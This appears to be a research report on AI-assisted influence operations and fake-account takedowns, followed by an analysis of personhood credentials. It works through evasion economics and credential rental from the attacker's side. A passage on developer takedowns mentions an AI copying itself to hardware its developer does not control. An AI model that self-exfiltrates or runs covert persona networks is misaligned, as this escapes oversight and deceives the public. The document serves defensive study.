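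The Russian networks in the table were small. One consisted of 24 accounts and Pages built around an invented think tank, the "International Burke Institute", which had a pseudo-scientific index of how sovereign each country was. Its operators spent about $6,400 on advertising and had at most 400 followers, which is at least $16 per follower. The network aimed at Hungary spent $1,400 and had 15,200 followers. It opened some of its Pages months before the campaign, filled them with genuine news, and renamed them all at once just before the campaign began. Simultaneous renaming is a sign of coordination because independent Pages would hardly ever do it.

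The number of accounts in a network is a poor measure of its audience. The network from Israel had 36 times as many accounts as the Iranian one aimed at Americans, but only three to four times as many followers. Most accounts in the network from Israel existed to comment, and few people would have had a reason to follow them.

Takedowns can also come late. Minval Politika's *Meta удалила сотни связанных с Ираном аккаунтов, нацеленных на политическую дестабилизацию Азербайджана* quotes Meta's previous threat report, from March 2026, on another Iran-linked network aimed at Azerbaijan. The network had been active since 2022 and had 367 Facebook accounts and 360 Instagram accounts, whose fake owners had invented families, schooling and jobs. In the model of upkeep, accounts that last for several years cost almost nothing to replace.

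### Doppelganger's return in smaller campaigns

Meta first reported Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian influence operation it tracks, in 2022. By late 2024, after repeated takedowns, the operation was running large numbers of crude advertisements from disposable accounts, without trying to build an audience. Meta's automated systems usually blocked the advertisements before anyone saw them.

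In late January 2026 this activity stopped for more than a month. It resumed in March with the same methods, now targeting Hungary, which was about to hold an election. Meta says it found and removed the Hungarian material before the vote. In late May the operation went back to targeting France and Germany.

Meanwhile, the organisations behind Doppelganger had started several smaller campaigns. Meta links these to the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, and to ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019. One campaign ran 21 accounts and Pages that imitated European and Ukrainian news outlets and had about 1,300 followers. Another supported a party in Armenia's June 2026 election and used the persona of a young woman in Berlin, apparently AI-generated, to appeal to Armenians abroad. It had about 9,600 followers on its Pages and 10,400 on Instagram. A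 third sent out opinion polls with leading questions, mainly about Moldova and the United States, and advertised the answers as if they were reliable statistics.

Meta argues that steady pressure forces the operators of coordinated networks to keep changing, which makes their campaigns worse and limits their reach. Doppelganger's record supports only part of this. Blocking its crude advertisements deprived the main operation of viewers, but the smaller campaigns that appeared alongside it gained thousands of followers, which the advertisements had not tried to do. The operators may also have had other reasons to branch out, such as new clients or cheaper AI tools.

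Meta says that disrupting such operations "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", and it keeps searching for networks that try to return. Its main conclusion is that detection based on behaviour still works against operators who use AI, because technical traces and links between accounts are hard to hide completely. It also says that it has not yet seen these operators widely use AI agents that plan and adapt by themselves, and that the defenders' advantage will probably not last indefinitely. Meta's defences are therefore still largely untested against the swarm of AI personas that Schroeder and colleagues fear.

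### Removal by AI companies

A social network has to guess which accounts belong together, but the company that supplies the AI may see a single customer writing for all of them. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a case from an OpenAI report in which comments that one ChatGPT account generated matched posts by six accounts on X. Asking the AI to reword the comments doesn't hide the link, since the company can see that request too. The commercial service that Anthropic caught in 2025 ran its 100 personas on Claude, so it faced the same risk of detection.

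OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), although that total includes networks used for scams and hacking. In June 2026, it reported banning two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, for covert campaigns about AI in the United States (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026)). Some of these users had also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage conversations on several social networks, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

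Banning a customer from ChatGPT doesn't affect the customer's social media accounts, so the AI company has to tell the platforms about them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on the ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, and Meta found the part of the network on its own platforms by following up information from OpenAI.

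A banned operator can also switch to another service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had asked it to edit status reports about a much wider set of covert operations. Those reports may have mattered more than the refusal, because they let OpenAI investigate the whole effort and describe it to others.

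AI companies can't cut off operators who run a model on their own computers, because the companies don't see the requests and have no account to close. Orlando and colleagues ran all 50 of their agents on one machine with a few data-centre graphics processors, using Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. TeleTwin also used a downloadable model. Social platforms would have to find such personas from their behaviour and devices alone.

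If an AI acts without orders but all its instances run on its developer's computers, the developer can read what every instance writes and stop them all at once, which is a far more complete takedown than any social network could manage. The developer would lose this ability if the AI copied itself to hardware the developer did not control.

### Why large removal totals don't show how many fakes remain

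Takedowns of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) account for a tiny share of the fake accounts Meta removes. Meta acted on 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's code on disinformation. In the same six months, it removed one CIB network that targeted countries in the European Economic Area. Meta estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth.

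Removals rose by 59%, and the estimated share of fake accounts rose too. A removal total measures a flow, so it can rise because platforms get better at removing fakes or because more fakes are created. The number of fakes that remain at any time is a stock, which depends on how many appear each day and how long they last, as in the earlier formula N = r × L.

Meta's 1.1 billion removals in the fourth quarter come to about 12 million a day. Suppose, using invented rates, that Meta catches 99% of new fake accounts within minutes and the other 1% survive for a year on average. Each day would add about 120,000 survivors, and their total would level off at about 44 million. Meta could then truthfully report both that it stops 99% of fake accounts almost at once and that tens of millions remain, which are the only ones that matter to an operator who wants influence.

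The 4% and 5% figures are better evidence of what remains than the removal totals are, but they are Meta's own estimates. They also count only accounts active on a given day, so they leave out inactive, stockpiled accounts.

Threat reports also have a selection problem, since they describe only networks that somebody caught. Meta found the networks it reported in 2026 through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, so a network that left none of these signs would be missing from the report unless somebody tipped Meta off.

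Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that takedown data are incomplete and lean towards what platforms already know how to find. Detectors trained on past takedowns reproduce this bias, and may become very good at finding networks that make the same mistakes as those already caught.

Takedown counts also depend on where investigators look. Since it began reporting, Meta has traced 53 CIB networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. But MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) summarises OpenAI's evidence of Chinese operations that ran thousands of fake accounts. Chinese operators may prefer other social networks, or Meta may be worse at finding them, and we can't tell which from the totals. *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026) reports on research by FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute that found Iranian, Russian and Qatari influence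 networks widespread in Israel shortly before an election. Meta had noted that Doppelganger dropped Israel from its targets in May, but that is weak evidence about what other operations were doing.

A method biologists use to count fish in a lake can help estimate how many networks go undetected. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that a platform finds 20 networks, outside researchers find 10, and 4 are on both lists. The researchers found a fifth of the platform's networks, so their 10 should be about a fifth of all networks. The total would then be about 50, of which the two groups found 26 and missed 24. This works only if the searches are independent. OpenAI's tip to Meta about the Burke Institute broke that condition, and a careful operator would escape both searches, so the true number would probably be higher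 than the estimate.

### Buying fake engagement and timing its removal

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, avoids the selection problem by buying fake engagement, such as likes, comments and views, from commercial sellers. It records the accounts that deliver the engagement and later checks which are still there. It published its sixth such test in January 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026).

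*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) examined how well platforms detect and counter purchased engagement. Between September and November 2025, the team bought engagement on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports that about €252 bought more than 100,000 units of engagement from over 30,000 fake accounts. Four weeks later, most platforms had left most of the accounts and engagement in place. VKontakte did best, removing 96% of the accounts identified.

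The price is less than one cent per account, about a tenth of what one phone verification costs on the cheaper platforms. Sellers can charge so little because they use the same accounts for many customers. That should make the accounts easier to detect, since they like and follow a mix of things that no single person would care about.

Results were similar in earlier editions. In the 2019 test, Bay and Fredheim found that four in five of the purchased engagements were still online after four weeks. They also reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, and more than 95% of the sample was still active three weeks later. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (2023) found that in 2022 no platform had improved on the year before, and that platforms removed a smaller share of fake accounts.

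Unlike takedown reports, these tests give a rough value for *L*, the average life of an account. If every account faces the same risk of removal each day and more than half survive 28 days, the average life is more than 40 days. On VKontakte, where 4% survived, it would be about nine days. In the earlier example, an AI maintained 10,000 accounts that each lasted ten days, and it paid $100 a day for replacement verifications at $0.10 each. If the accounts lasted 40 days, it would pay $25 a day.

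Meta may look harder for covert political networks than for fake likes. It says that it gives priority to fake accounts that seek to cause harm, and Bay and Fredheim estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement served commercial purposes. Researchers could test takedowns more fairly by planting a small network of accounts with a shared message and timing how long the platform took to find all of them.

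## How does a personhood credential limit each person to one account?

A personhood credential is a digital credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing who they are, and each issuer gives a person at most one. Detection and takedowns shorten the life of a false account, but the operator can open another for the price of a phone verification. If a platform required a personhood credential, the operator would have to find another person to open another account.

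### The 2024 proposal

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) sets out what such a credential should do. It endorses no particular system because its 32 authors disagreed about who should issue credentials and on what evidence. It discloses that Sandro Herbig of Tools for Humanity, the main developer of the iris-scanning credential system World, contributed to the ideas. Sam Altman co-founded both Tools for Humanity and OpenAI, where three of the authors worked.

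The proposal requires an issuer to give each person only one credential, which means checking newcomers against everybody already enrolled. The issuer must also make credentials expire or ask holders to prove themselves again from time to time, so that stolen credentials stop working. To protect privacy, a holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

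Adler and colleagues expect the credential to keep out AI because an AI can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. The offline step can happen before enrolment. A passport can serve as evidence because its holder once went through an in-person process to get it. But the issuer must be able to tell a real passport from a picture of one, and Adler and colleagues warn that AI can already fake a selfie with a driving licence.

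As far as anyone knows, the assumption about cryptography is sound, because neither people nor machines can efficiently solve the mathematical problems it relies on. But an attacker can avoid those problems by breaking into a phone or an issuer's computers.

The paper lists three benefits. A forum could limit how many accounts each person holds, making it harder for one operator to pose as many people. A banned user could not return under a new name. An AI assistant could show that it acts for a real person without naming that person. The paper illustrates these benefits with invented companies, such as a discussion site called Veritalk, so they are predictions, not trial results. It also lists four areas of risk: unequal access to services, less willingness to speak freely, too much power for issuers and platforms, and attacks or mistakes.

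### How a service recognises a repeat without knowing the person

A service has to recognise somebody who signs up twice without learning who that person is or what they do elsewhere. Cryptographers solve this with a nullifier, a code that is always the same for one person at one service but different at every other service.

Semaphore, a published protocol that World ID used in its original design, works roughly like this:

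1. Ann's phone picks a very large random number, her secret, and keeps it.
2. The phone scrambles the secret into another number, called a commitment, using functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
3. The issuer checks that Ann is a person who has not enrolled before, then adds her commitment to a public list.
4. When Ann joins a forum, her phone scrambles her secret together with the forum's name. The result is her nullifier for that forum.
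5. The phone sends the forum the nullifier, with a proof that it comes from the forum's name and the secret behind some commitment on the list.
6. The forum checks the proof and compares the nullifier with those it has already accepted. If it finds a match, somebody is trying to sign up twice.

A person's code, or nullifier, stays the same at one service but changes at another because it is calculated from both the person's secret and the service's number. In a toy version, the forum's number is 5 and a shop's is 7. The nullifier is the remainder after raising the service's number to the power of the person's secret and dividing by 23.

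| Person | Secret | Nullifier at the forum | Nullifier at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 9 | 11 | 15 |

If Ann tries to open a second account at the forum, her phone produces 8 again and the forum refuses. The shop knows her only as 4, which doesn't reveal that she is 8 at the forum. Anyone could try every possible secret with numbers this small, but real secrets have far too many possible values for that. Semaphore also uses a more complicated scrambling function.

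The proof in step 5 is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind man who thinks they are identical. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann, who can see the colours, says each time whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Her answers convince him that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. The proofs in personhood credentials use different mathematics and take a single message.

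In the same way, the forum can confirm that Ann's commitment is on the list but can't tell which one is hers. This hides her among everyone enrolled, so a list of millions protects her much better than a list of ten.

Semaphore keeps the proof short by arranging the list as a Merkle tree. It scrambles each pair of commitments into one number, then does the same with pairs of the resulting numbers until a single number remains. Proving that a commitment belongs to the tree takes one extra number per level, or 25 for a list of 18 million people. Semaphore allows up to 32 levels, enough for about 4.3 billion commitments, or one each for roughly half of humanity.

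Lost phones are harder to deal with. If the issuer replaces Ann's secret, she also gets new nullifiers, so every service treats her as a new user and any ban on her no longer applies. If the issuer refuses, she loses access to everything that requires a credential. Adler and colleagues suggest that strict limits on replacement strengthen the one-per-person rule, while easy replacement protects people from theft and accidents.

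### The real limit on accounts

"One person, one account" is true only if a service accepts one issuer and allows one account per credential. Suppose it accepts *I* issuers, each of which has enrolled *P* people, and allows *A* accounts per credential. Each issuer has given out at most P credentials, so all of them together have given out at most P × I, and

accounts at the service ≤ P × I × A

If the issuers have enrolled different numbers of people, the sum of those numbers replaces P × I. A service can allow three accounts per credential by using three names for itself, such as "forum 1", "forum 2" and "forum 3", because each name gives a different nullifier. Adler and colleagues mention three unlinked accounts as a possible choice.

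One person can therefore hold at most I × A accounts, where I is the number of issuers and A is the number of accounts allowed per credential. With five issuers and three accounts per credential, the limit is 15. An operator who wants 10,000 accounts would need the credentials of 667 people, compared with 10,000 people if each could hold only one account. A troll farm with 400 employees could run 6,000 accounts using only its own staff's credentials. An AI with nobody to enrol for it could not hold any accounts under either limit.

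Adler and colleagues want several issuers because a single issuer would hold too much power, even though this lets each person hold more than one credential. Unlimited credentials would do nothing to stop mass deception, so they argue that a small number per person is the best compromise.

The formula counts only accounts that the service requires a credential for. It also assumes that people keep their credentials to themselves. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), an analysis of what makes Sybil attacks expensive, notes that such schemes offer guarantees only to the extent that holders can't sell or share their credentials.

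A dishonest issuer can break the limit because it controls who goes on the list. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 4 million have enrolled. Its government could add a million commitments for people who do not exist, and the total of 5 million would look plausible. The zero-knowledge proofs would work for the fake commitments too. BeInCrypto reports that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has warned that hostile governments could fabricate identities. One dishonest issuer can therefore break a service's limit, even if every other issuer the service accepts is honest.

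### Wrong matches among 18 million people

The issuer still has to find out whether a newcomer has enrolled before. World ID, the largest proof-of-personhood system, checks by scanning the irises, the coloured rings around the pupils. According to an older white paper reproduced by WorldDAO, the user's phone first creates a public and a private key. A device called the Orb then photographs the irises, turns their patterns into a string of bits called an iris code, and links that code to the user's public key.

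World's computers then compare the code with those of everyone already enrolled. They use secret sharing, which splits each code into fragments that reveal nothing separately. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) notes that the published version of this method assumes that most of the organisations running it are honest and that all of them follow the procedure. It also shows that, even after a correct comparison, the same person could get two credentials if the list of enrolled codes changes before they are enrolled, so the issuer must confirm that the result still holds.

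The comparison can fail in two ways. A false match mistakes a newcomer for someone already enrolled, so the issuer turns away an honest person. A false non-match fails to detect that a person is already enrolled, so the issuer gives them a second credential.

False matches become more common as the list grows, because every newcomer has to differ from everyone on it. If the rate per comparison is *p* and *N* people have enrolled, then

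expected wrong matches per newcomer = N × p

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 18 million people enrolled, a false-match rate of one in a million would give each newcomer about 18 wrong matches, so almost nobody new could join. With a rate of one in a trillion, the system would wrongly reject about one newcomer in 55,000. It would have wrongly rejected about 160 people in total while the list grew to 18 million.

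A system can reduce false matches by requiring both eyes to match. If a single-eye comparison wrongly matches two different people with probability *p*, and errors in the two eyes are independent, the two-eye rule wrongly matches them with probability *p*². But the rule also misses more returning people, because an error in either eye is enough to prevent a match. If a single-eye comparison misses a returning person with probability *q*, the two-eye rule misses them with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)², which is nearly 2*q* when *q* is small.

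WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, from the same white paper, gives single-eye error rates for three systems. The table applies these formulas to them.

| System | Wrong matches per newcomer, one eye | Wrong matches per newcomer, both eyes | Repeat enrolments missed, both eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, cautious estimate for Worldcoin | 18 | 0.00002 | 1.0% |
| Results reported by John Daugman | 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.03% |
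| Algorithm from the company NEC | 0.2 | 0.000000002 | 8.8% |

The systems were tested under different conditions, so the table is a poor guide to which is best. It does show why a project of World's size needs to compare both eyes or use a stricter threshold for a match. The white paper likewise found that a rule that counts a match in either eye would fail at a few million users.

Independent measurements support the claim that irises differ enough. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, Daugman estimates that an iris code contains as much randomness as 245 tosses of a fair coin. Codes from different eyes disagree in about half their bits, and hardly ever in fewer than 30%. Daugman developed the method himself, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested his predictions with 1.2 trillion comparisons and found false match rates close to those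 he predicted. When NIST counted two codes as a match only if at most 28% of their bits disagreed, it measured one false match in 40 billion comparisons. With both eyes and a limit of 29%, Daugman calculates a rate of about one in 10²⁰, so even 12 billion people would probably not produce a false match.

Faces contain much less randomness than irises. If face recognition software makes one false match in every thousand comparisons, which Daugman describes as a good result, a group of 38 people is more likely than not to contain two whom it confuses. The software cannot tell identical twins apart, although their irises differ as much as those of strangers.

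Missed repeats matter more for limiting an AI's identities. Their rate doesn't rise as the list grows, because the system can catch a repeat only by matching it to that person's own earlier record. At the 1% rate in the table, if 1,000 helpers each tried to enrol a second time, they would get about ten extra credentials. That would barely weaken the limit, provided the issuer restricts how often each person can try.

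The rates in the table come from people who were not trying to avoid a match. In the BioBind team's test on faces, cooperative subjects who changed their appearance escaped detection in 1.8% of attempts to enrol again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three tries would succeed about 5% of the time. This figure does not carry over to irises. A comparable test of deliberate evasion with irises would be more useful than another measurement on honest users. The team's design assumes that staff supervise enrolment and limit attempts. World plans to adapt the Orb for self-service, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*, which could leave no staff present to recognise someone who has enrolled before.

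### World's size and new business in 2026

By World's own count, more than 18 million people now hold its proof of being human, according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026). World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and claimed nearly 18 million across more than 160 countries in March 2026. At that average pace, it would have reached about 22 million by October 2026, so growth seems to have slowed sharply. The Biometric Update article on World's new strategy gives 450 million users, which is probably an error.

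World has enrolled 18 million people, about 0.2% of humanity, so a general social network that required World ID would shut out nearly everyone. According to Biometric Update, an executive of Tools for Humanity said that people had used their credentials 150 million times, an average of about eight times each. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up.

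In April 2026, World replaced its protocol with a fourth version. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* explains that a credential previously belonged to the device used at enrolment. Users now have an account that works on several devices, and they can change its keys or recover it if they lose a phone. This eases the replacement problem, because users can keep the account after losing any one key. Coinlive adds that outside computers now help generate the single-use nullifiers.

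A "one-time" nullifier could mean two things. A service might accept each nullifier only once and reject a second sign-up because it produces the same one. Or the nullifier might change with every check, which protects privacy better but doesn't expose a repeat sign-up unless the service also has some other marker that stays the same. A service that wants one account per person should find out which kind it is getting.

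On 18 October, World launched a set of products for banks and other financial firms, its first for a specific industry. They cover customers' identities, video calls and AI agents that act for verified people. The Block notes that the announcement named no bank that uses them and gave no prices. Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* lists Pantera Capital and Bain Capital among the "design partners". Pantera led World's $52.5 million token sale in July, and a Bain affiliate took part, so their involvement is weak evidence of independent demand. The launch fits World's change of strategy after recent layoffs. World plans to charge the services that check credentials, keep World ID free for users and concentrate on five countries.

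### Orders to stop scanning and delete data

World's legal troubles are mostly about privacy and consent. It initially gave cryptocurrency to people who agreed to a scan, and critics called the payment a bribe, as The Conversation reported when Kenya suspended the project in 2023. Biometric Update lists regulatory pushback in Kenya, Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal and South Korea.

Spain's data protection agency told the project in March 2024 to stop collecting data there, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same in May. South Korea fined it that September. In December, Bavaria's data protection authority, which supervises the project for the EU, ordered it to provide a proper way to delete iris data. In January 2025, Brazil banned payments for scans, and that May, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country. Adler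 and colleagues note that some governments' earlier restrictions were later lifted.

Deleting a person's data conflicts with the one-per-person rule. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* relays the company's claim that the Orb sends its data to the user's phone and then permanently deletes its own copy. But the system must keep something about each person's irises to recognise anyone who tries to enrol twice, so World keeps the fragments of the iris codes. A person who could have those fragments erased could enrol again, but refusing to erase them would leave people no way to withdraw from a biometric database. Adler and colleagues suggest a "right to be forgotten" to reduce issuers' power, but to preserve the limit it would have to leave some trace of the person, or cancel the old credential before allowing a new one.

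People can change a password after a leak, but the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US defence research centre, points out that they can't replace their irises. It also warns that hostile states may try to compromise Orbs or acquire credentials from unsuspecting users.

### Documents, vouching and gatherings

An issuer can avoid biometrics by relying on identity checks that a government has already done. For example, a state could give one credential to each holder of a tax number without being able to trace its use. British Columbia already issues a similar credential. The EU's digital identity wallet, an app for official documents, could provide another basis, but it would limit accounts only if each service always received the same code for the same person. Otherwise, a user could generate a new pseudonym and open another account with it.

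Document numbers are also hard to keep secret. If a nullifier came only from a citizen number and a service's name, anybody with a list of citizen numbers could calculate everyone's nullifiers and identify the account holders. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of attack with a function whose key is divided among several computers, so that no single computer can calculate a nullifier. The design uses credentials signed by an existing issuer to build a registry with one account per person.

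Documents also vary in how well they identify a unique person. Someone with two nationalities can have two passports, and would get two credentials if each country issued its own. Around 850 million people have no official identification, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues.

In vouching systems, existing members confirm that newcomers are real people. *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (Buterin, 2023) argues that if Alice, Bob, Charlie and David are all verified and say that Emily is a real person, she probably is. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) describes a working system in which members certify each other under rules about the network's shape and how much time must pass. Vouching needs no government or scanner, but it shares the weakness of SybilGuard and its successors, since an AI that can gain real people's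 trust may also get their certifications.

At a pseudonym party, everyone meets in person at the same time and each participant gets one token. Gatherings in different places must overlap in time, or people could travel from one to another and collect more than one token. The idea resembles Douceur's simultaneous tests, but it relies on physical presence instead of computing power, and even the richest attacker has only one body. PopCoin and Encointer, two cryptocurrencies that pay a form of basic income, use such gatherings.

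| Route | Why one person should get only one credential | Main way the limit fails | Who has trouble joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan | No two people have the same irises | The scan misses a returning person | People far from a scanner, or with some eye disorders |
| Government document | The state keeps one record per person | The state invents people, or a person has several nationalities | Stateless people and others without papers |
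| Vouching | Members know the newcomer | Members vouch for a persona or for one person twice | People who know no members |
| Gathering | Nobody can be in two places at once | Organisers hand out extra tokens | People who can't attend at the set time |

Gatherings come closest to limiting each person to one account without requiring personal data, but they take a lot of time. If 18 million people each spent two hours, including travel, on a gathering four times a year, that would take 144 million hours a year. Adler and colleagues cite much smaller memberships for systems without a scanner. In 2022, Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members and Idena had several thousand.

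### Exclusion, concentrated power and coercion

A rule that excludes AIs because they have no identity papers or body will also exclude some people. Refugees may be unable to get or keep a credential, and older people may find repeated checks difficult. Adler and colleagues reply that services can make credentials optional, and that several kinds of issuer would reach more people than one kind would. They also expect credentials to help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for use online.

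Optional credentials may not stay optional in practice. The paper argues that once honest AI agents can easily prove that somebody trustworthy stands behind them, others start to distrust any agent that doesn't. The same reasoning applies to people. If most users of a forum have a verified badge, readers may ignore everyone without one, including a refugee who had no way to get it. Adler and colleagues accept that readers might discount unverified speech, and treat this as a risk to manage.

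Issuers decide who counts as a person online, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Platforms gain power too, because the limit that stops a banned spammer from returning also makes a mistaken or political ban much harder to escape. The proposed safeguards include audits, open-source software, democratic oversight and competition between issuers. Competition helps only if platforms accept several issuers, so that a person rejected by one can use a credential from another.

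Buterin's main objection is that zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the risks of limiting each person to one identity. Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks in ZK-based one-ID-per-person systems* reports his view that the risks come "specifically from attempting to uphold a one-identity-per-person property". Today, people can keep one account under their own name and another for opinions that might get them fired. According to BeInCrypto, Buterin warns that if each person can have only one account, "all of your activity must de-facto be under a single public identity".

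If a nullifier depends only on the user's secret and the service's name, police who force Ann to reveal her secret can calculate her nullifier for every service. If the services also hand over their lists, the police can find all her accounts, including those she never mentioned.

Buterin's *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) proposes, as an ideal, that *N* identities should cost N². If one identity cost $1, three would cost $9 in total and 10,000 would cost $100 million. An ordinary person could afford a few, but a budget 100 times as large would buy only ten times as many. This would be less strict than a hard cap but stricter than the verification market, where the price per account is flat.

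But a system can charge N² only if it knows which identities belong to the same buyer, which is the problem it was meant to solve. If the operator of 10,000 accounts had 100 people buy 100 each, the total would fall from $100 million to $1 million. Buterin accepts that the ideal is hard to reach, but thinks a mix of different identity systems would come close. A person could get a second or third identity from other issuers, but each extra one would take more effort as the easy sources ran out.

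Adler and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, with several issuers and several accounts per credential. Allowing three accounts instead of one would give everyone two extra pseudonyms, but it would also give an operator with 1,000 helpers 3,000 accounts instead of 1,000.

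## Can verified identities be bought, rented or lent to an AI?

A personhood credential proves that a person enrolled at some point, but not that the same person is writing the posts now. Any phone or program that holds the secret number for Ann's credential can produce the proof a forum requires. If Ann sells that number to an AI, the forum still gets a valid proof and has one account for one credential.

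Once holders are willing to sell, a hard cap becomes a price. Suppose an issuer has enrolled *P* people, a service allows *A* accounts per credential, and a share *s* of holders would hand theirs over for a given rent. An operator who offers that rent can hold

N = A × P × s

accounts. The share *s* rises with the rent, so a richer operator can hold more. It doesn't need to be large. With 18 million people enrolled, as World claims, and one account each, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts has to find one willing holder in 1,800.

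### Idena's paid participants

The fullest record of a market in verified identities comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network that launched in August 2019 and promised every verified person one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the network until May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds its tokens, so both had an interest in the network looking healthy.

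Idena used timed puzzles instead of biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all members had the same two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle was a set of photos that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Few people could solve the puzzles for two accounts in that time, and hardly anyone could do it for three. Bots failed the puzzles throughout the study period, although today's models might pass.

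Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up 20% of everything an account earned. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw that money, and doing so closed the account. Few buyers would risk a purchase, because the seller could take their payment, withdraw the locked money and leave them with nothing.

So operators paid for people's time instead. In 2020, groups of accounts began sending their earnings to a single address at the same time. That December, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who were paid in local currency to solve the puzzles or find others to solve them. Some operators gave their recruits altered software that hid the secret key, so the recruits never controlled the accounts they kept active.

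Idena couldn't tell how big the pools were. In March 2021 it decided to bring them into the open by letting accounts join a declared pool, which also made pools cheaper to run. Until then, every account had needed its own node, a program that stays online to help run the network. If each of *a* accounts earns *r* per round, its holder's time costs *t* and a node costs *n*, the pool's profit changed from

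a × (r − t − n) to a × (r − t) − n

A pool of 100 accounts saved the cost of 99 nodes. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, while accounts outside any pool shrank from 62% to 27%. The table, whose rows overlap, shows who controlled what in May 2022.

| Group, May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The three largest operators | 19% | 24% |
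| The 23 operators of the biggest pools | at least 40% | 48% |
| All pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% |

For the second row, Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. All showed signs that somebody other than the members held the keys, such as many accounts closing at the same moment and sending their savings to the operator. The researchers then used transfers between pools to group the 31 pools under 23 operators. They didn't examine 84 smaller pools, which held another 21.5% of accounts, so the true concentration was probably higher.

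The ledger can't show whether members had agreed to this. The study infers that most had not, or had not understood it. Part of its evidence is that nobody advertised a service for looking after keys and members hardly ever complained about operators. This evidence is indirect, and some members may have been content with the deal. Whether they agreed makes little difference to a limit on identities, because one operator controlled the accounts either way.

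Members' pay is also uncertain. An account earned its operator roughly $2 to $14 per round, for at most half an hour of a member's time. The study didn't observe how much of this operators passed on to members, but assumed they paid at least the local wage, which it put at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. Half an hour at those wages would cost $0.36 in Indonesia and $1.09 in Russia.

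Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that Idena kept out bots but not "humans acting like programmable bots". They also argue that operators turn to rental once a system has made sales difficult, so a network that still has a black market in accounts may not have reached the rental stage. They would not try to ban pools, because distinguishing exploitation from honest cooperation would take mass surveillance. They prefer many overlapping identity systems that give less weight to people who act as a bloc, but this proposal is only a sketch and has not been tested.

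Idena is an imperfect guide to social media because it paid people to hold accounts. A pool of accounts therefore earned money for its operator, whereas an AI that wanted many accounts on an ordinary social network would have to pay the rent itself.

### The rent on 10,000 identities

Idena's figures allow a rough estimate of that rent. Suppose rounds take place every two weeks, the middle of Idena's range, or about 2.14 times in a 30-day month. The lowest rent an operator could expect to pay per round is the local wage for half an hour. A holder who knew what the account was worth on Idena would want something closer to the full reward. For comparison, an operator who maintains 10,000 accounts without proof of personhood pays about $3,000 a month, if each phone verification costs 10 cents and accounts last ten days on average.

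| 10,000 accounts | Payment | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 10 cents per replacement | $3,000 |
| Rented at the Indonesian wage | $0.36 per round | $7,700 |
| Rented at the Russian wage | $1.09 per round | $23,400 |
| Rented at Idena's lower reward | $2 per round | $42,900 |
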